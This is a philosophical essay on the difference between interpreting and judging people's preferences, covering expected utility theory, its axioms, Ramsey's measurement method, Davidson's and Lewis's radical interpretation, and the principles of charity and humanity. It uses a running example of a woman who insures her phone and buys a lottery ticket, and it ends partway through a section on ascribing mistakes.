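# Intelligibility and rationality in interpreting another person's preferences

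## How does understanding a person's preferences differ from judging them?

Interpreting a person means working out what she believes and wants, usually from her choices, while prescribing means saying what she ought to prefer. Both tasks use decision theory, the study of how beliefs, desires and choices fit together. Using one theory for both causes trouble, because people depart from it in regular ways that other people understand well.

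We can understand why someone wants something without thinking the choice sensible. Suppose a woman insures her new phone and buys a lottery ticket on the way home. The lottery pays out much less than it takes in. The insurance costs far more than the repairs it is likely to cover, and she could replace the phone from her savings. A friend can easily understand both purchases. The woman would love to be rich, and the ticket is her only chance of that; she would hate to crack the screen in the first month and pay twice. The friend may still tell her to drop both, because she is paying a bad price to take on one risk and to be rid of another.

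### Utility, probability and expected utility

A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. Many economists take it to be a disposition to choose one option when both are available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that one option is more desirable, and they use that judgement to explain the choice. The second view more easily allows for a person choosing what she does not prefer.

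*Utility* is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, by her own lights. It need not follow money or pleasure: someone who badly wants a stranger to be happy gives the stranger's happiness a high utility. *Probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely she takes something to be. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

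EU(act) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Expected utility theory is the view that one ought to prefer the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean. She thinks her boat has a 50 per cent chance of being seaworthy. Sailing has a utility of 200 for her if the boat is sound and 20 if it is damaged, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should go. If she thought the boat was less than about 44 per cent likely to be sound, she should stay at home.

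The sum uses utilities rather than dollars because money brings less satisfaction the more of it one has. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces this idea to Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer. In 1738 Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a person's total wealth is its logarithm. Suppose the woman with the phone has $20,000, a replacement costs $800, and she has a one-in-twenty chance of needing one this year. Her average loss is $40. On Bernoulli's proposal, she should pay at most just under $41 for full cover, the price at which the logarithm of what she has left equals 0.95 × log 20,000 + 0.05 × log 19,200, so a $90 policy is a poor buy. She should also never pay more for a lottery ticket than it returns on average, since with logarithmic utility a gamble is always worth less than its average payout in cash.

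However, expected utility theory doesn't require her to have Bernoulli's utility function. She may enjoy daydreaming during the week before the draw. If so, the daydreaming counts among the outcomes, and the ticket may be worth its price. The friend who advises her not to buy it has therefore already guessed what she wants.

### The axioms and the representation theorems

Few people could state their own utilities precisely, so a theorist needs a way to infer them from preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff, the theorist offers her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as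 1, then Bangkok must be 0.75, because 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The end points are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is 4), but Bangkok is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

Frank Ramsey had used the same method in 1926 to measure belief. If a person wants a prize, doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands, and is equally happy for the prize to depend on heads or on tails, then she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

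In the boat example, we calculated a preference from utilities. Here we work backwards from preferences to a utility or a belief. This is possible only if the person ranks gambles by their expected utility. The theory's axioms are conditions on her preferences alone that determine whether she can be described that way.

*Completeness* is the axiom that, of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. If a preference is a disposition to choose, this is nearly automatic, since she will have to pick something. If a preference is a judgement, the axiom seems much less obvious. Many people have no view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty, and it is hard to see what is irrational about having none.

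*Transitivity* requires that someone who likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. The usual defence is the money pump. Someone who broke the rule by strictly preferring Amsterdam to Cardiff would trade an Amsterdam ticket for a Bangkok one, trade that for a Cardiff one, and then pay a little extra to swap back to Amsterdam, ending with her original ticket and less money.

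Under the axiom of *independence*, if two gambles give the same chance of the same prize, that shared part should make no difference to which of them she prefers. The most famous violation occurs in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, there are a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. But if the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize. Those tickets still pay the same under either option, so by independence the change should not have affected the choice. Yet the reason people give is easy to follow. It would be awful to draw ticket 1 and get nothing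 after turning down a sure $2,400, whereas in the second choice no prize was certain.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added a fourth condition, *continuity*, which requires that no outcome be so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. People who say they would never risk their lives for $10 do cross the street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. In 1944 they proved that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This is a *representation theorem*. Leonard Savage proved a stronger one in 1954, for acts whose outcomes depend on uncertain events with no stated odds. A theorist can derive both a utility function and a single probability function from preferences that satisfy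 his longer list of axioms.

These theorems are strong results, but they do not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. Showing that requires separate arguments, such as the money pump. The theorems also do not show that people obey the axioms, or that a person who does so performs any calculation in her head. They cannot establish whether one woman wants Cardiff more than another does, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

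Thoma points out the most serious gap for an interpreter. The theorems show that a person who obeys the axioms *can* be represented as maximising expected utility, but other representations may also be possible, so a further argument is needed to show that the numbers match her actual beliefs and desires. Theorists disagree about what utility is. Those whom Thoma calls constructivists treat utilities as a convenient summary of preferences, so a person who breaks the axioms has no utility function. Realists think utilities measure something in her mind, such as the strength of her desires, and can therefore say that she wanted one thing and chose another. The friend in the phone shop talks like a realist, because telling someone that a purchase does not serve her own ends assumes that she still has those ends when she buys something that doesn't serve them.

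### Three uses of one theory

Buchak separates three things that people do with decision theory. A choice that does not fit the theory means something different in each.

| Use | Question it answers | What a misfit means |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | What ought she to prefer, given what she believes and wants, or given her other preferences? | She has fallen short of the norm. |
| Interpretive | What does she believe and want, given what she prefers? | She slipped on this occasion, or the interpreter cannot make sense of her. |
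| Descriptive | What do people in fact choose? | The theory is wrong and needs changing. |

Violations do not refute a normative theory, however common they are. Widespread bad arithmetic does not refute arithmetic, and expected utility theory can still be the right standard even if most gamblers are bad at odds. A normative theory fails if its norm is the wrong one, or if nobody could break it, since a rule that every conceivable choice satisfies gives no guidance. Violations do count against a descriptive theory. When psychologists found that people reliably fail to maximise expected utility, descriptive theorists largely gave up that assumption and built other models. The best known is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In it, people first simplify their options, then weigh outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point rather than as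 total wealth.

Interpretive theorists, by contrast, kept expected utility. In the versions Buchak discusses, a person is unintelligible if we cannot use that theory to interpret their choices as the product of beliefs and desires. But real people are clearly intelligible, since the purpose of interpretation is to make sense of them. They also appear to violate the theory, which would not be much of a norm if they didn't. These claims conflict, so at least one must be given up.

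Buchak proposes reading a person's preferences as a whole. A man who goes running at seven most mornings but sometimes sleeps through the alarm still prefers to exercise in the morning. A woman who takes her umbrella whenever rain is at least as likely as not, but one day leaves it behind when rain looks likely, still dislikes getting wet. The interpreter looks for the set of preferences that obeys the axioms and is closest to the person's own, and infers the person's beliefs and desires from that set. Someone who had exactly those preferences would be the person's *ideal counterpart*. Only a person with no close counterpart can't be interpreted. So on Buchak's account, normative and interpretive theorists assume the same norm but apply it with different strictness. The normative theorist asks whether every preference conforms, while the interpretive theorist assumes that they more or less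 do.

Buchak argues that the two uses also depend on each other. She adapts a case from Savage in which a man will add $200 to the price of a car if it comes with a radio, but would not pay $200 to have a radio fitted to the cheaper car. An adviser can tell him that his preferences are inconsistent without knowing anything else about him, but to say more she has to interpret him. If his other choices suggest that he wants the $200 more than the radio, then giving up the radio would make his purchase match his desires, while having one fitted later would mean revising those desires. Interpretation depends even more strongly on the norms used to judge preferences. Buchak holds that if philosophers came to think some other norm was the right one for rational preference, interpreters would have to adopt it too.

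According to Buchak's (2009) review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez gives decision theory three roles: guiding one's own action, assessing someone else's, and explaining and predicting behaviour. Buchak treats the first two as a single normative use. Bermúdez's assessor must also judge whether the person framed her problem properly and ranked the outcomes acceptably, which Buchak's need not do. Separating guidance from assessment makes sense because, as Thoma notes, a theory might be right about which choices are rational and still be poor advice, if people who try to calculate expected utilities do worse than people who follow a rule of thumb. For example, the woman in the phone shop may do better with the rule "Do not insure what you can afford to replace" than by attempting the calculation.

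Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can play any two of the roles he assigns it at once. Since he also thinks the roles are inseparable, he concludes that no version can play even one. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, he traces one conflict to choice over time. When theorists make room for people who stick to their resolutions, the standard for assessing a choice can differ from the one that guides it. If someone resolves to go to a bar without drinking and then drinks, an onlooker who sees her life as a whole can fault her for breaking the resolution, but at the bar she has only her present preferences to reason from. In her review, Buchak finds most of the case for conflict convincing but rejects the final step to the conclusion that no version can play even one role. She argues that if assessment covers things people cannot themselves deliberate about,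 such as how they framed a problem, its force cannot depend entirely on its usefulness to them in deliberating, so a theory could serve for assessment alone.

The two also disagree over explanation and prediction. Bermúdez thinks one formal theory must do both, while Buchak allows them to be separated, and the lottery ticket suggests that she is right. A shopkeeper who has sold the woman a ticket every Friday for a year can predict this Friday's sale without understanding why she wants one. Her friend may understand the hope behind the purchase but have no idea whether she will buy another.

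### Rational and intelligible

Here, a preference is *rational* if it conforms to the norms of a stated normative theory, by default the axioms of expected utility theory. This thin sense lets a person want almost anything, provided her preferences are consistent with one another. A preference is *intelligible* if an observer can see what the person was after and how the choice served it, even if the choice was mistaken. In the versions of interpretive theory that Buchak describes, being intelligible just means coming close enough to satisfying the axioms. The definition used here is wider and leaves open whether every intelligible preference must also be nearly rational.

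Understanding a person's preferences and judging them seem to be different tasks in the case of the switch in Allais's choices, and perhaps also in the case of the ticket and the insurance. An interpreter can treat the man's sleeping through his alarm as a slip because it is rare and conflicts with the rest of his behaviour. But buying long odds and over-insuring against small losses are habits, and both may come from probability weighting, the tendency to give a small chance more weight than its stated probability. If so, an interpreter who corrects the woman's preferences to fit the axioms may remove something that explains what she did. An interpreter who leaves it in needs a standard other than the axioms for telling a good reading of her from a bad one. That interpreter must also answer philosophers who accept a principle of charity, which says that an interpreter should, as far as possible,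 ascribe the beliefs and desires a person ought to have. This raises the question of whether the standard for understanding someone must also be the standard for advising her.

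## Why do interpreters assume that people are roughly rational?

A choice depends on both what a person believes and what she wants, but an observer sees only the choice. The woman in the phone shop paid $90 to insure a phone that would cost $800 to replace. She may think she is clumsy. If every dollar matters equally to her, the policy is worth buying once she puts the chance of a breakage above 11.25 per cent, because 0.1125 × 800 = 90. Or she may put the chance at one in twenty but mind a breakage at least as much as losing $1,800, which would also justify the purchase because 0.05 × 1,800 = 90. A friend who knew either how likely she thought a breakage was or how much she would mind one could work out the other, but a friend who knew neither could not tell which explanation was right from the purchase alone.

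Interpreters usually get round this by assuming that the person is roughly rational, meaning that she tends to choose whatever has the highest expected utility for her. This assumption relates her beliefs, desires and choices in one equation. A single choice isn't enough to work out both her beliefs and her desires, but a well-planned series of choices can be.

### Ramsey's method

According to Buchak, most philosophers in 1926 thought that degrees of belief had no place in a serious theory unless someone could measure them through behaviour. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to measure them. He assumed that people have consistent preferences, rather than arguing that they should, and worked out what an observer could then learn about them. Carole Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, sets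 out the method in the form that the American philosopher Donald Davidson later used.

The theorist starts with the coin, which gives him an event that the person thinks exactly as likely as not. She wants the money and has no other stake in how the coin lands. Let p be her degree of belief in heads. If she is indifferent between a gamble that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails, then

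p × u($100) + (1 − p) × u($0) = p × u($0) + (1 − p) × u($100)

which holds only if p is one half. The theorist does not need to know how much she wants the $100.

Next, much as with the holiday lotteries, he uses the coin to build a scale of value on which $0 counts as 0 and $100 as 10. He looks for the sure sum that she values as much as the gamble on heads. Suppose it is $40. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5, so $40 has a utility of 5. He then offers her $40 on heads and nothing on tails. If she values that gamble as much as a sure $18, then $18 has a utility of 2.5. He fills in the rest of the scale with more gambles. Lee gives the general rule that if she is indifferent between tossing the coin for x or y and tossing it for w or z, then u(x) + u(y) = u(w) + u(z), so the difference in utility between x and z equals the difference between w and y.

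With the scale in hand, he can measure her belief in anything else. Suppose that $22 has come out at 3. He offers her either $22 for certain or $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. In units of utility, that is a choice between a sure 3 and "10 if it rains, 0 if not". If she prefers the sure sum, he lowers it, and if she prefers the gamble, he raises it. If she is indifferent at 3, then

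3 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0

and her degree of belief in rain is 0.3. She must again have no stake in the event itself. If her garden needs watering, the $100 arrives together with something else she wants, and 0.3 is no longer a measure of belief alone.

Every step relies on the assumption that she maximises expected utility. As Lee points out, the theorist must also assume that $100 is worth the same to her in every gamble, that her preferences are transitive, and that only utilities and probabilities affect her choice. If she hates waiting for a coin to land, she might accept $30 in place of the gamble on heads, and the theorist would mistake her dislike of suspense for a fact about how much she wants money.

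An observer who never gives up the assumption of rationality has to explain every oddity as an unusual belief or desire. In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage considered people who, like the woman with the phone, buy insurance to avoid risk but also buy lottery tickets, which add risk. They kept the assumption that people maximize expected utility, and proposed that such people have a utility curve for money that bends one way over some amounts and the other way over others. That may be true of some people, but an observer would reach the same conclusion about someone with an ordinary desire for money who gives small chances too much weight.

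### Davidson's experiments

In the 1950s, Davidson ran experiments on choice with the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Earlier theorists had avoided the problem of two unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs match the objective odds. Davidson and Suppes distrusted this assumption because a person may not know the odds, so they used Ramsey's method to infer beliefs and utilities together.

At that stage they treated rationality as a hypothesis that could turn out false. If their predictions failed, they wrote, they would have to revise the formal model, how they applied it to people, or both. They also admitted that they were simplifying by assuming that a person's preferences don't change during testing.

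Some predictions did fail when Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of options. Some of the early choices were intransitive, but the intransitivities gradually disappeared without any reward or feedback, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Ramsey's theory describes preferences at a single time, so it cannot explain why merely making choices should change later ones. When Davidson pooled each person's choices across all the trials and counted the option she had picked more often from each pair as the one she really preferred, almost no inconsistencies remained. He could not construct a formal theory to explain these results, and he gave up experimental psychology.

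Lee argues that these results led Davidson to a much stronger claim, that rationality is a condition of having preferences at all. By 1974 Davidson took the experiment to show how easily an observer can find a consistent pattern in someone's choices, and he suggested that we may dismiss the exceptions as failures of perception or execution. He compared measuring preferences to weighing things. If a stone is heavier than a brick and the brick is heavier than a book, then the stone is heavier than the book. It is hard to think of an experiment that would persuade us otherwise, because we would blame the scales for any contrary result. Davidson thought the transitivity of preference was nearly as secure, because an observer can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes.

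The experiment only weakly supports this strong conclusion. Davidson thought that people had consistent values from the start and got better at choosing in line with them. But he also observed that making choices alters later choices, so people may have formed some of their preferences during the sessions. The pooled figures do not distinguish between these explanations, because they include the later trials, in which people were already consistent. And if an observer dismisses every inconsistency as a mistake, no pattern of choices could count against his view that people have consistent values.

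Lee objects that Davidson's method hid some of the failures that psychologists later found. Davidson and Suppes counted a person as indifferent between two gambles if she chose one of them on one occasion and the other on another. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did not need this rule, because they went back to telling people the odds and assuming that people believed them. They found that people often reverse their preferences when an experimenter describes the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains. Davidson and Suppes would have recorded each reversal as indifference. But Kahneman and Tversky's approach also has a weakness, since someone who is told that a chance is one in a hundred may think it is higher.

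In the 1980s Davidson made some room for irrationality by dividing the mind into parts, each largely consistent within itself, that can conflict with one another. Lee notes that he never used this idea to explain the psychologists' findings, and she prefers his earlier attitude. She would treat rationality as a physicist treats a frictionless plane, as a deliberate simplification that makes a problem manageable and that he corrects later. The sociologist Max Weber had recommended the same approach to a stock exchange panic, in which we first work out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm and then bring in fear to explain the difference. On this view, interpreters assume rationality because it is a useful place to start. If someone regularly departs from it, they add the departure to their account of that person and need not doubt that the person has beliefs and desires.

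### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's stronger claim became central to his philosophy of language. He used the term *radical interpretation*, a play on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's "radical translation", for working out what a speaker believes, wants and means from her behaviour, without already understanding her language. Suppose a stranger looks out of the window during a storm and utters an unfamiliar sentence. The sentence may mean that it is raining, if that is what she believes, or that the gods are weeping, if she believes that instead. We need to know what she believes to tell what she means, but we can't easily find out what she believes without understanding what she says.

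Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) models its solution to this problem on decision theory. Ramsey had worked out people's beliefs and desires together by assuming that they maximise expected utility. Davidson proposed to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together by assuming that her beliefs are mostly true and fit together. The storm then makes rain the better reading, unless her other remarks suggest that she means the gods. This assumption is the principle of charity. Davidson held that interpreters cannot do without it, because if we cannot find a reading on which a creature is mostly rational, we have no reason to think that it believes or says anything.

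David Lewis published his own account in 1974. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis imagined we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs and desires from them. The first of Lewis's two principles, *Rationalisation*, says that we should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as much expected utility, given those beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done. The second, *Charity*, says that we should ascribe the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis suggested that these are roughly the beliefs we would have reached if we had had Karl's evidence and learned from it in our usual way, and the desires our own basic values would give us if we had his beliefs.

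Rationalisation alone would allow some strange readings. Karl might have raised his arm to hail a taxi, but he might also want to bring down the moon and believe that raising his arm will do it. Raising his arm makes sense on either reading. Charity rules out the second, since nothing in Karl's life has given him a reason to believe he can bring down the moon, and few people would want to. But we would learn too little from charity alone, because it leaves out what Karl actually does.

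The principles can also conflict, as they do over the lottery ticket. Suppose the woman has read the odds printed on the back. If we say that she thinks she has a good chance of winning, buying the ticket is rational, but her evidence doesn't support her belief. If we say that she believes the printed odds and wants money in the ordinary way, her beliefs and desires are reasonable, but buying the ticket is a mistake. Lewis's rule is to choose the interpretation that best satisfies the two principles together. But a friend who wants to help her needs to know whether her mistake lies in what she believes, in what she wants or in how she acts on them, and we can't tell that from the rule.

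According to Elliott, Lewis later thought his 1974 paper was too behaviouristic and too focused on the individual, since what a mental state usually does in human beings may matter more than what it does in Karl. Lewis also made clear that he required only near-enough rationality, not perfect conformity to decision theory.

### Is acting a way of aiming at expected utility?

A weaker standard also lets Buchak make expected utility a condition of being intelligible while admitting that intelligible people violate it. She reads a person's beliefs and desires from the preferences of that person's ideal counterpart. The alternatives are worse. If we called violators unintelligible, we would have to say that a neighbour who buys a lottery ticket isn't acting on beliefs and desires at all. If we explained every choice by some belief or desire that made it rational, an adviser would have nothing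 to correct.

The counterpart's preferences are not the real person's, so Buchak has to explain why the real person should be said to have the beliefs and desires behind them. She holds that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, whether or not one succeeds, and that the counterpart's preferences are the ones the real person is aiming to satisfy. On her view, anyone who acts has this aim, even if they aren't thinking about expected utility.

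Buchak recognises that this argument needs two separate claims. The first is that action aims at whatever norm correctly describes taking the means to one's ends. The second is that expected utility theory is that norm. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second.

Buchak thinks that maximising expected utility is only one of several norms a rational person may adopt. A person may also care about how bad the worst outcome of a gamble is, or how widely its outcomes vary. An interpreter must then discover how the person deals with risk, as well as what she believes and wants. This makes a large difference to Ramsey's last step. Suppose the woman is indifferent between the sure 3 and the gamble on rain, and the utility scale is correct. If she maximises expected utility, she thinks rain is 30 per cent likely. But if she is cautious, and gives the better prize a weight equal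 to the square of its probability, then 3 = p² × 10 and p is about 0.55. A theorist who wrongly assumes that she maximises expected utility will conclude that she thinks it probably won't rain, when in fact she thinks it probably will.

Observing someone for longer may not reveal what she is aiming at. If an archer's arrows scatter all around the bullseye, it is reasonable to think she is aiming at it. If they land close together on the left, she may be aiming at something else or she may have a bent sight, and you can't tell which from the holes in the target. We might learn more by watching whether she adjusts once she sees where the arrows landed. Sleeping through an alarm now and then is like the scattered arrows, but a settled habit of betting on long odds is like the cluster on the left, so an interpreter can't assume that it is a mistake.

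The Carlsmith experiment gives some evidence that people aim at consistency, since its participants became more consistent without anyone correcting them. But they improved in transitivity, which many norms besides expected utility require. A person can rank all her options transitively and still violate independence by switching in Allais's choices. The experiment therefore does not show that the participants were aiming at expected utility.

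Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011, on empirical grounds, that a person's ideal counterpart, who maximises expected utility, does not reveal what the person believes and wants. Buchak thinks an interpreter could respond to this evidence in two ways. He could still hold that action aims at the correct norm, and look for a norm that people come closer to following. Or he could accept expected utility as the norm and stop assuming that action aims at it. He could then use a descriptive theory to find out what a person believes and wants, and advise her to maximise expected utility given those beliefs and desires. Buchak says we must choose between these responses by arguing about the norm, not by experiment. She adds that if people depart wildly from expected utility and still do well in life, we have a reason to reconsider whether it is the correct norm.

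If the interpreter takes the second course, he can use one standard to understand a person and another to advise her. This is consistent with the idea that acting involves an aim. Suppose a beginner at chess brings her queen out early in every game. She is trying to win, and she thinks her strongest piece will do the most damage if she uses it at once. Once we know both her aim and how she thinks she can achieve it, we understand the move and can explain why it is a bad one. If we treated the move as an approximation of the best one available, we would overlook the mistaken idea that led her to make it.

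### Decision theory and everyday explanation

Another reason Lewis relied on expected utility theory is that he thought it set out systematically what everyone already knows about belief, desire and choice. Philosophers call this everyday knowledge *folk psychology*. If Lewis was right, an interpreter who uses the theory is doing more carefully what the friend in the phone shop does without thinking. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that expected utility theory and folk psychology are less alike than Lewis supposed.

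In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down. A decision theorist who lists the options as "coffee" and "tea" has more trouble. On each day she would have put up with some inconvenience to get the drink she chose, so she was not indifferent, and she seems to prefer coffee to tea and tea to coffee. To make her preferences consistent, he has to describe the options in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, how late she is running and whether she is using the last tea bag. The preferences in his model are between these detailed outcomes, while the desires in the flatmate's explanation have simple objects, such as the taste of coffee.

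Thoma argues that the detailed preferences explain very little by themselves. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another, and when an adult asks why, she answers that she preferred it. The adult would think she was making fun of him, because he wanted to know what she liked about the card, such as whether it completed a set or would help her in a game. A full description of the card and the situation wouldn't tell him either, because he still wouldn't know which features she chose it for and which she put up with. The flatmate's explanation is better because a liking for coffee also helps to explain behaviour on many other mornings.

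Thoma also doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences. On an ordinary morning she makes coffee because she feels like it. She has no view about drinking coffee on a day with no meeting, enough milk and time to spare, yet she acts for a reason and may well do what best serves her desires. A defender of Lewis could reply that something in her must be weighing these considerations, because she would have made tea if there had been a meeting. Thoma grants that there may be some unconscious weighing, but she sees no need for a detailed preference in between, since the weighing could lead directly to the choice. She concludes that we should treat the preferences in a decision model as a summary of what a person chooses. We can then look for patterns in the summary and infer the simpler desires that explain them.

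Thoma's conclusion leaves the interpreter some use for consistency. He can infer that a person likes coffee only if she tends to choose it when nothing else is at stake. He also needs to know something about her beliefs before he begins, and Thoma accepts that he must describe the options as she understands them. If the jar marked "coffee" contains tea and she doesn't know it, he can't infer from her reaching for it whether she likes tea.

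But he can understand why she drank the tea just by knowing that she wanted to be calm and thought tea would help, without showing that she maximised expected utility. Similarly, the friend in the phone shop does not need numbers to understand why the woman bought the lottery ticket. She needs probabilities and strengths of desire when she asks whether the woman's desire to be rich was strong enough to justify the price at those odds.

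## What makes a preference intelligible, if not its rationality?

The friend in the phone shop can understand the lottery ticket without checking whether the woman's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Even if she knew that someone's preferences obeyed them, she might still be baffled, because the axioms restrict only how preferences fit together, not what a person wants. As Buchak notes, decision theorists often trace this tolerance of any desire to David Hume, who held that a man could prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger without going against reason.

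In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he wants to pot a seedling or look for worms, we understand him. But we no longer understand him if he says he doesn't want it for anything and can't name anything good about having it. His preferences may still be perfectly consistent. He might prefer two saucers to one and a sure saucer to an even chance of one, and an economist could use Ramsey's gambles to measure the utility he gets from mud. Wanting mud isn't very strange. Some people crave earth, especially during pregnancy, and we can understand them once they tell us they like the taste. Anscombe's man is puzzling because he can't tell us anything like this.

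The American philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn used the case to argue that a mere tendency to do something gives a person no reason to do it. The case also poses a problem for interpreters, because an observer could easily predict what the man will do, and soon establish that he prefers a room with its radio on to the same room with its radio off, but still have no idea why.

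Some people's preferences are inconsistent but easy to understand. Savage's car buyer, for example, will pay $200 for a radio as part of a new car but not to have one fitted separately. Most of us can see why. To someone who has just agreed to spend $20,000, another $200 seems like very little, but a separate $200 bill is something to think about.

A woman prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but she prefers $110 in thirty-one days to $100 in thirty, since she will have to wait a month anyway. She can hold both preferences today without breaking any of the axioms, because the four options are all different. The conflict appears thirty days later, when the second choice has become a choice between $100 that day and $110 the next. If she hasn't changed, she will take the $100, overturning her plan without having learned anything new. Her reversal is still intelligible to anyone who has decided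 to start a diet next Monday.

| | Her preferences are consistent | Her preferences conflict |
|---|---|---|
| We can see what she is after | She takes an umbrella because it looks like rain. | She plans to wait a day for an extra $10, then doesn't. |
| We can't see what she is after | She craves a saucer of mud, but not for anything. | Her choices change from hour to hour in no pattern. |

Buchak's interpreter could easily interpret the man who wants mud. His preferences already obey the axioms, so he is his own ideal counterpart. Buchak could fairly say that she asks for less than Anscombe did. She wants to know what a person believes and wants, and we do know what this man wants. But a friend who asks why someone did something usually hopes to learn more than that, and she can't use the axioms to judge whether she has learned it.

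### Understanding people as human beings

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed replacing the principle of charity with a *principle of humanity*. An interpreter who follows it looks for a reading on which the other person's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in much the same way as her own. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he is not a philosopher. Out of sight, a philosopher is drinking a real martini. Paul has no way of knowing about that man, so it is much more likely that he means the man in front of him and is wrong about both the drink and the profession. Grandy's interpreter prefers this reading because she can explain Paul's mistake, whereas if he meant the man he can't see, his remark would be true only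 by luck.

Davidson's version of charity already allowed for some errors of this sort. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, recalls Davidson's example of a man who sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, another kind of two-masted boat. The man may have poor eyesight, or someone he trusts may have taught him the wrong way to tell the boats apart. Davidson thought we should not hold the mistake against the man's rationality in such circumstances. So he excuses mistakes that people had good reason to make. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can also accept mistakes made without good reason, provided they are the kind human beings make.

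Lewis moved in this direction after 1974. On his later view, as Elliott reconstructs it, we know what belief and desire are from the roles they play in folk psychology. An interpreter relies on two groups of principles that describe those roles. The *principles of fit* connect mental states to their usual causes and effects. A state of Karl's brain counts as seeing something round only if round things usually cause it, and another state counts as intending to raise his hand only if it usually makes his hand go up. If Karl has beliefs and desires that make raising his hand a good idea, they should usually lead to that intention. The interpreter must also consider what Karl would do if he had different evidence. Karl may count as afraid of clowns even if no circus has ever come to his town, because he would run if he saw one.

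Lewis thought that many different sets of beliefs and desires would pass these tests equally well, so he added *principles of humanity* to choose between them. These limit the basic desires people can have, what they find plausible before they have any evidence, and what a belief or desire can be about. One desire he wanted to exclude was to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Suppose that Karl knows he was born on a Tuesday. He would look after his health in the same way whether he had this desire or simply wanted to live a long time, so we can't tell from his behaviour which desire he has. We attribute the simple desire to him because it is the one a human being would have. Lewis treated Anscombe's example in the same way, writing in 1994 that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

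Lewis also expected little rationality from people. He thought expected utility theory described standards we would like to meet, but that meeting them would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so we take shortcuts. In everyday life, we assume only "imperfect, near-enough rationality" of each other. Elliott points out that this gives Lewis two ways to explain why someone falls short of the ideal. Her beliefs and desires may not be working as they normally do in human beings, perhaps because she is exhausted. Or they may be working normally, and the normal way may itself be less than ideal. The second explanation may fit a woman who buys lottery tickets, in which case an interpreter doesn't need to look for anything that went wrong.

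Elliott therefore rejects the common view, which he says Buchak shares, that Lewis wanted interpreters to make a person come out as rational as possible. Lewis warned more than once against rationalising people too much, and he would have had no reason to do so if he had wanted that. An interpreter who expects only near-enough rationality can stop once she has found an ordinary desire and an ordinary mistake that explain buying the ticket, while one who aims for as much rationality as possible will keep looking for a desire that justifies it.

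However, Lewis never worked out the principles of humanity in detail. He gave a few examples of what they exclude and left the rest to what we all know about people. He also gave no measure of "near enough", so two interpreters who both accept his view could disagree about whether a particular mistake is too large to be believed.

### Calling a choice a mistake

We need some limit on ascribing mistakes, because an interpreter who could ascribe them freely could explain anything. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five versions of such a limit. The mildest rules out only assuming in advance that people are irrational, while the strictest rules out ever interpreting them as irrational. They defend the middle version, that we should not judge people irrational unless we have evidence for an account of what they are doing instead of following the norm.

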